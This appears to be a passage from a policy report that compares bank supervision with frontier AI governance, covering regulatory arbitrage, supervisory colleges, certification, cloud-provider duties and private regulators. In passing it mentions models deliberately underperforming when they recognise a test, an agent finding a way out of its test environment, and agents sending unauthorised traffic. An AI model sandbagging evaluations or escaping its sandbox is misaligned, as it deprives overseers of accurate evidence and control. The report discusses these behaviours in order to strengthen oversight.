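Outsiders currently depend on companies' permission to fill this gap. Anthropic let the evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and a reason to have a public authority that can read such evidence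 in confidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies, and describes plans to give several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors. No law requires this access, so Anthropic could later withdraw it.

### Would moving abroad change the duties?

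Suppose Dunmore trains its next model in a data centre in the Gulf, runs it there and signs contracts with its customers through a new subsidiary in Singapore.

| Change | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model abroad | No change if Dunmore offers it in the EU | Probably no change while the developer is in California | No change if Dunmore still deploys it in New York |
| Run it on servers abroad | No change | No change | Probably no change while New Yorkers use it |
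| Sell through a foreign subsidiary | No change; a provider outside the EU generally needs a representative there | Affiliates' revenue still counts | Probably no change |
| Stop offering the model locally | Most duties for that model probably end | Duties for internal use remain | Duties remain if Dunmore develops or operates it in New York |

Most of these moves achieve little, because EU duties still apply to a model with European customers. Brinsa adds that, since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office also supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both. Dunmore therefore could not get a different supervisor for its chatbot by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

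California's reach is less certain. SB 53 does not say where the training has to happen, but the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even if farmers raised them in other states. That law regulated sales in California, so the state would find it harder to defend applying SB 53 to a model that a Singapore subsidiary trained in the Gulf and never offered in California.

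A developer could therefore reduce its duties most by moving its work on a model to another jurisdiction and using the model only internally. If Dunmore's Singapore subsidiary trained and ran the model only for its own research, the EU would probably have no product to regulate and California's claim would be doubtful. The British institute could only ask for access, and China's rules would not apply. Dunmore's duties for that model would then depend mostly on Singapore's rules.

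The plan would work only if the people moved too. If Dunmore's researchers used the model from San Francisco, it would still be in internal use in California. The US government could also use export controls to stop Dunmore from sending its technology or expertise abroad.

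## Which lessons from banking carry over to frontier AI?

The most useful lesson from banking is that when only some supervisors cooperate, companies can move risk beyond their oversight. This may matter even more for frontier AI, because one place without oversight could be enough to host a dangerous model. The remedies are harder to transfer because bank supervision depends on agreed measures of risk and on supervisors who can give orders, and frontier AI has little of either.

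### Do the same conditions hold?

Banks moved risk when rules differed between countries, the activity could move, the group kept the profit wherever it did the business, and each supervisor saw only part of the group.

The rules for frontier AI differ across jurisdictions. Dunmore, the hypothetical developer in San Francisco, faces different thresholds for safety duties in the EU and California, and British law doesn't require it to submit its models for testing.

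Training a frontier model is harder to move to another country than a loan, but using a finished model is easier to move. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), frontier models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Dunmore can't move such a data centre to escape a law, but it can rent computing in another country. It can also copy a finished model like any other file, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a model takes much less computing than creating one.

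An AI group keeps what its foreign subsidiaries gain, perhaps more securely than a banking group does. The supervisor in Singapore can stop Ostrander, the invented bank, from moving cash it earns there out of the country. But if Dunmore's Singapore subsidiary uses a model to discover a better training method, it can explain the method to head office in a phone call.

Supervisors also see only parts of a frontier developer. A bank has a home supervisor that looks at the whole group, but Dunmore has no equivalent. Heim and colleagues add that authorities often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

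Frontier AI should be easier to supervise than banking in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers and most are in the United States or China. An agreement between those two governments could cover most frontier AI, whereas the Basel Committee has members from 28 jurisdictions. But the two governments are rivals, and each worries that restraint would help the other. Trager and colleagues also expected the knowledge needed to build frontier models to spread to more countries.

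### Copied models and distant harm

A loan that Ostrander moves from Frankfurt to Singapore is no longer in Frankfurt, but when Dunmore copies a model to Singapore, the original stays in San Francisco. An order to delete one copy leaves the other in place, so an authority needs to know about every copy. If Dunmore published the model's weights, anyone could run it, and there would be no single company where a supervisor could be based, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes.

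The harm may also fall far from the company. Trager and colleagues give the example of someone who uses AI to design a biological weapon in one country and releases it in another. A host country therefore has less reason to supervise. Suppose hosting a lightly supervised laboratory brings a small country 10 units of investment and taxes, and creates an expected harm of 100 units, spread evenly over 50 countries. The host bears only 2 units of the harm and comes out 8 ahead, while the other 49 countries together lose 98.

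Banking has a milder version of this problem. When bank risk shifts to another country, that country usually bears much of it, which gives it a reason to join an agreement. A country that hosts an AI laboratory may need some other reason, such as access to chips or markets.

### Measuring the risk

Bank supervisors in different countries can all ask for a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The ratio is imperfect, and banks have found ways to inflate it, but supervisors broadly agree on what it means. Frontier AI has no equally accepted measure. The closest is training computation, which becomes less informative as developers learn to train equally good models with less of it.

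Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes three measures for models that developers use internally. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Suppose that Dunmore has an unreleased research agent and a public chatbot:

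| | Computation | Autonomy | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Public chatbot | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The agent appears slightly riskier, even though no customer uses it. But if a second supervisor put the agent's reach at 0.05, its result would fall to 1.35 × 10²⁵ and the chatbot would appear much riskier. The two supervisors would then apply their strictest controls to different systems because they disagreed about one judgement, and a developer would have a reason to prefer one of them.

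Mehta's second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to break a model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with more access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour of sending it questions from outside. The third measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, but a good score could be misleading because models sometimes recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

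Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and proposes a pilot to calibrate them. Basel's risk weights are estimates too, so the lack of exact figures doesn't rule out using access weights. But AI lacks a history of comparing such estimates with actual losses, and building one for the worst risks would mean suffering those losses.

### What would count as coverage?

For banks, researchers measured coverage as a share of a group's foreign assets. A share is a poor measure for AI. Suppose a frontier training run takes 1% of the world's AI computing power. An agreement that covered 95% of that power would leave enough outside it for five such runs, and a developer needs only one. A better test is whether the largest uncovered pool of computing power could train or run a frontier model.

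Coverage also requires more than a signature. A useful standard is whether some authority must learn that a model exists and has the power to inspect it, order the company to stop using it, and share its findings with other authorities. California only partly meets this standard for Dunmore's internal models, because it receives summaries of their risks but has no duty to test the models. Gaps in supervision can therefore arise in San Francisco as well as abroad.

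Foreign regulatory gaps are most plausible in countries with large data centres, plenty of electricity and few rules on frontier models. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are obvious candidates because all three have been attracting AI data centres. China presents a different kind of gap because it has its own frontier developers and its rules mostly concern services for the public. Military AI is another gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample. Governments often don't publish their military rules, so outsiders can't tell whether unpublished rules exist.

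The forecast that partial cooperation would push frontier AI into these gaps is based on banking. Developers seem most likely to turn first to internal use at home, since they can keep their staff and computers where they are. To move abroad, they would also need chips. A few companies make the best chips and the American government controls their export, so it could refuse to supply a country that did not supervise frontier AI, which is a more convenient way to apply pressure than bank supervisors ever had.

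### One lead supervisor

The most direct way to copy banking would be to give each developer a home supervisor for the whole company. An American authority would examine all of Dunmore's models, including internal ones and those in foreign subsidiaries, much as the Federal Reserve oversees Ostrander's whole group.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision as a precedent (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the evaluator METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

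These evaluators lack the powers of bank supervisors. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, explained the difference in a CNBC report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank examiners can make a bank stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close, while the evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thought the arrangement would look much like an internal compliance department if an AI company could pick its evaluators, control what they see and ignore their conclusions.

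Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning the evaluators into supervisors. All participating laboratories would contribute to a fund that paid the evaluators, so that no laboratory paid its own examiners. The evaluators could stop a company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. The laboratories could agree to this by contract first, and legislators could make it compulsory later. The precedent they cite is the New York clearing house, which operated before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house examined its member banks when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination.

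The clearing house precedent is encouraging but incomplete. Banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other, so expulsion was a serious penalty. A laboratory that left a supervision contract would lose some public trust but could keep training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, and limits on the speed of development.

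A lead supervisor might also favour its own country. Bank supervisors tended to step in later when more of a bank's assets and deposits were abroad, and an American authority might tolerate AI risks that fell mainly on foreigners while the profits stayed at home. Other countries could reduce this bias's effects by keeping their own powers over what Dunmore sells to their citizens, as host supervisors do with a bank's subsidiary. That would help less with a model Dunmore used only internally, since the other countries would have no product to ban.

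A supervisor with strong powers may still not use them in time. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Hill also warns that continuous supervision is expensive, which favours large companies over small competitors. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, because a company with enough money for a frontier training run can probably afford an examiner too.

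### A college for AI

Authorities could cooperate without choosing a leader. In a supervisory college for Dunmore, the American, European and British authorities would share test results and incident reports about the company, and each would act under its own law.

Mehta's proposal would give such a college reports to share. Each country would have a coordinator, such as the AI Office in the EU or the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, and all would use the same reporting form, which would cover dangerous abilities, signs that a model might escape control, security breaches, and hidden flaws such as backdoors. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of experts with a plan ready for that kind of problem. If Dunmore's agent found a new way out of its test environment, other laboratories could fix the same flaw before their own agents found it.

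Companies may object that a report shared among several governments is much more likely to leak, and that a leaked report could help both competitors and attackers. Mehta would address this by standardising the facts that companies report without asking for trade secrets. This works better for security settings and the scope of a model's use than for evidence of an attack, where the useful details may be the dangerous ones. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, said in the CNBC report that testing a model from outside can show whether it can do something dangerous, but that judging the whole system may require its instructions, permissions and logs of what it tried to do.

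A college would also learn about problems only after someone had recognised them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to report unexplained warning signs, rather than only "serious incidents", might have produced a report in May, but it would also send the authorities many false alarms.

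### The network that exists today

The closest thing AI has to a supervisory college is a network of government AI institutes, set up in November 2024 according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The network's members have tested AI agents together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed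 its first guidance on good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable.

| | Banking college | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supervise one bank | Improve methods of testing AI |
| Members | That bank's home and host supervisors | Nine countries and the EU |
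| Who convenes it | Home supervisor | Britain, as coordinator |
| What members share | Information about the bank | Test methods, guidance and results of joint exercises |
| Powers over companies | Each supervisor's own | Vary widely: the AI Office can order changes, the British institute can only ask |

The network's published work gives no member a right to see another's confidential findings about a developer. China, the Gulf states and Malaysia are not members. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government's DSIT presented the change as reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

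Supervisors can't usefully share results measured in different ways. If British and Japanese testers learn to get the same result when they test the same model, they will have done some of the work that made capital ratios useful to bank supervisors. The members disagree more about how much to share than about whether to share. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help people misuse a model or train it to pass the test.

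### Conditions on market access

A country that can't supervise Dunmore's laboratory can still decide whether Dunmore may sell there. Host countries can already restrict a bank whose home supervisor is too weak. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to show that someone competent supervises all of its models before it could sell any of them.

UNU suggests a "governance passport", an auditable record of how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models, as a condition of entering a market. A passport for each product would not cover models used only inside the company, so the condition would have to apply to the company as a whole. Dunmore could then sell its chatbot in France only if an approved authority could also inspect the research agent in San Francisco.

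Dunmore might prefer to leave a country that set this condition. A small country that set it alone would probably lose the chatbot and learn nothing about the agent. The EU would have a much better chance of learning about the agent because leaving the EU would cost Dunmore more. Several smaller countries could improve their chances by setting the same condition together.

### Certifying countries

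Trager and colleagues extend this to whole countries by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify governments instead of companies. It would check whether a country's rules met a minimum standard, and the country's own regulator would oversee its laboratories. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods that contained or depended on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips to them.

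Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground an aircraft. The United States can ban airlines whose home country fails to meet the standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, goes further and evaluates whether authorities carry out the rules they have written. AI would need similar evaluations, since a country could otherwise adopt a model law, hire too few inspectors to enforce it, and attract laboratories that want to avoid stricter supervision.

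Trager and colleagues also suggest that a country should get a certificate only if its own law includes the trade restrictions. Sanctions usually require governments to agree each time they act. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to agree with each other to avoid them.

The trade restrictions would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can see where an aircraft is registered, but they can't see whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Trager and colleagues mention forestry, where auditors follow certified wood from the forest to the shop, and also methods for marking digital files. Marks would help trace the model itself, but they would help less with a brake design that an engineer copied from the model's answer.

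The largest difficulty is political, because if the United States or China refused certification, the other members would have to give up a large share of the world's best AI or ignore their own rule. Trager and colleagues would start with a smaller group of countries and let others join later. This approach could work against a small country that tried to become a haven, but the group would struggle to discipline the countries where most frontier developers are.

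Governments may also fear that inspectors will steal secrets, as some believe happened in nuclear inspections. Leaving inspections to national regulators reduces that risk but makes it easier for a government to cheat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) explores an international agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would get access to advanced chips, and this incentive to join could outweigh the 8 that the host country gained in the example above. The incentive would weaken if a country could get equally good chips from a supplier outside the agreement.

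### Duties on cloud providers

Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers, the companies that own the data centres, could secure AI models, record who uses large amounts of computing, check what customers tell the authorities, and cut off customers that break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

Suppose that Dunmore rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is

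10,000 × 2,592,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just above the EU's threshold for safety duties. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills. It has to estimate the speed, and at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second the total would be only 7.8 × 10²⁴. With basic technical data on how hard the chips worked, it could probably tell which figure was closer, and whether Dunmore was training a model or running one. Without seeing the customer's code and data, it couldn't tell what the model learned from or whether Dunmore had run a required safety test.

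Some leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Google, for example, would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to computing that a company provides to itself, but the authorities would then be relying on self-reporting again unless they also inspected the provider.

Developers could also take their business to a provider in a country without such duties, so Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption". Their case study was an American executive order on AI, which the government has since revoked. They also expect foreign governments to worry about American companies monitoring their customers, and recommend privacy standards and more research on how to win those governments over. Making record-keeping a condition of American chip export licences would also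 help.

### Private regulators with public licences

Governments may lack the expertise to examine frontier models. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that they license private regulators instead. A government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, and the government would audit whether the regulators achieved those outcomes. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would supervise.

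The proposal suits multinational companies. A private regulator could get licences in the United States, France and Singapore and examine the whole of Dunmore for all three. An ordinary public authority can't easily do this because its powers stop at the border. Governments could also recognise each other's standards, so that a test done for one counted in another.

But if Dunmore chooses its regulator, it has a reason to choose a lenient one. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts. Hadfield and Clark rely on governments to audit the regulators and set rules that protect their integrity. This should work for harms that happen often. If an insurer's private regulator let through too many discriminatory decisions, there would be evidence within months.

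It works much less well for catastrophes. If a lenient regulator raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%, there would still be a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of no disaster in ten years, and the regulator's record would then look as good as a strict competitor's. Governments would have to judge regulators by their methods, which requires some of the expertise they hoped the regulators would supply. Mehta suggests combining the two approaches, with private regulators sending reports to a public coordinator that looks for problems across the industry.

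### The case for different rules

All of these remedies would make countries' rules or supervision more alike, which is not always an improvement. If every country adopts the same mistaken rule, regulators cannot discover the mistake by comparing results across countries with different rules. Before the 2008 crisis, international standards treated highly rated mortgage securities as fairly safe, and banks in many countries held too many of them. A worldwide computation threshold could fail in the same way if every regulator kept watching large training runs while smaller ones produced the dangerous models.

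Officials could also learn much more from different rules than from a single one. New York, for example, will give developers less time than California does to report a critical incident. After a few years, officials could compare what developers filed in the two states and see whether the shorter deadline brought earlier warnings or just more rushed reports.

A single regulator is also a single target for lobbyists. Lancieri and colleagues argue that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in shaping the EU's rules in its own interest, and that American technology companies have done the same at home. They fear that harmonisation could come about because companies persuade every government to regulate lightly. But UNU points out that a complicated mix of national rules may also protect the companies that are already strongest, because large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of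 legal systems and small ones can't.

These arguments are most persuasive where a country mainly bears the results of its own choice, as when France and Singapore want different rules on credit scoring. They are less persuasive for a model that could cause a disaster anywhere, because the country with the weakest rule sets the risk for everyone. There is a good case for holding such models to a common minimum standard, with countries free to set stricter rules.

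Mutual recognition is a compromise between a single shared rule and separate national ones. The EU already lets personal data flow to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate, and Sharma in Völkerrechtsblog suggests the same approach for AI safety standards. Each country would keep its own law but accept another's checks where they achieved much the same result. The countries would still need a common way to measure that result, so they might do best to harmonise tests and incident reports first and leave more of the rules to national governments.

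### Four possible outcomes

Lancieri and colleagues describe four ways the world's AI rules could develop. The last column of the table shows how the remedies above would apply to each.

| Outcome | What it means | Most promising remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries regulate separately and tolerate some arbitrage | Colleges, duties on cloud providers |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Certification, a lead supervisor, shared private regulators |
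| Brussels effect | One powerful jurisdiction's rules spread worldwide | Conditions on market access |
| Fragmentation | Countries insist on separate systems, whatever the cost | Incident hotlines, little else |

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* (2025) explains that governments face a trade-off. If they tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit them. If each government tries to stop that by extending its own law abroad or closing its market, companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. This could lead groups of countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, though competition for the technology divides even friendly governments.

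In 2025 Lancieri and colleagues expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries would insist on independence in areas like data centres and training data but cooperate where the benefits were clear. They thought worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect were both unlikely in the short to medium term. Events since then mostly fit the forecast. The United States sets its own rules on which chips China may buy or rent, the EU enforces its own law, and the institutes' network cooperates on test methods, where countries give up little by agreeing.

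The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would connect the two countries with most of the frontier developers, whereas the network of AI institutes includes only one of them. It would not give either country the right to inspect the other's laboratories.
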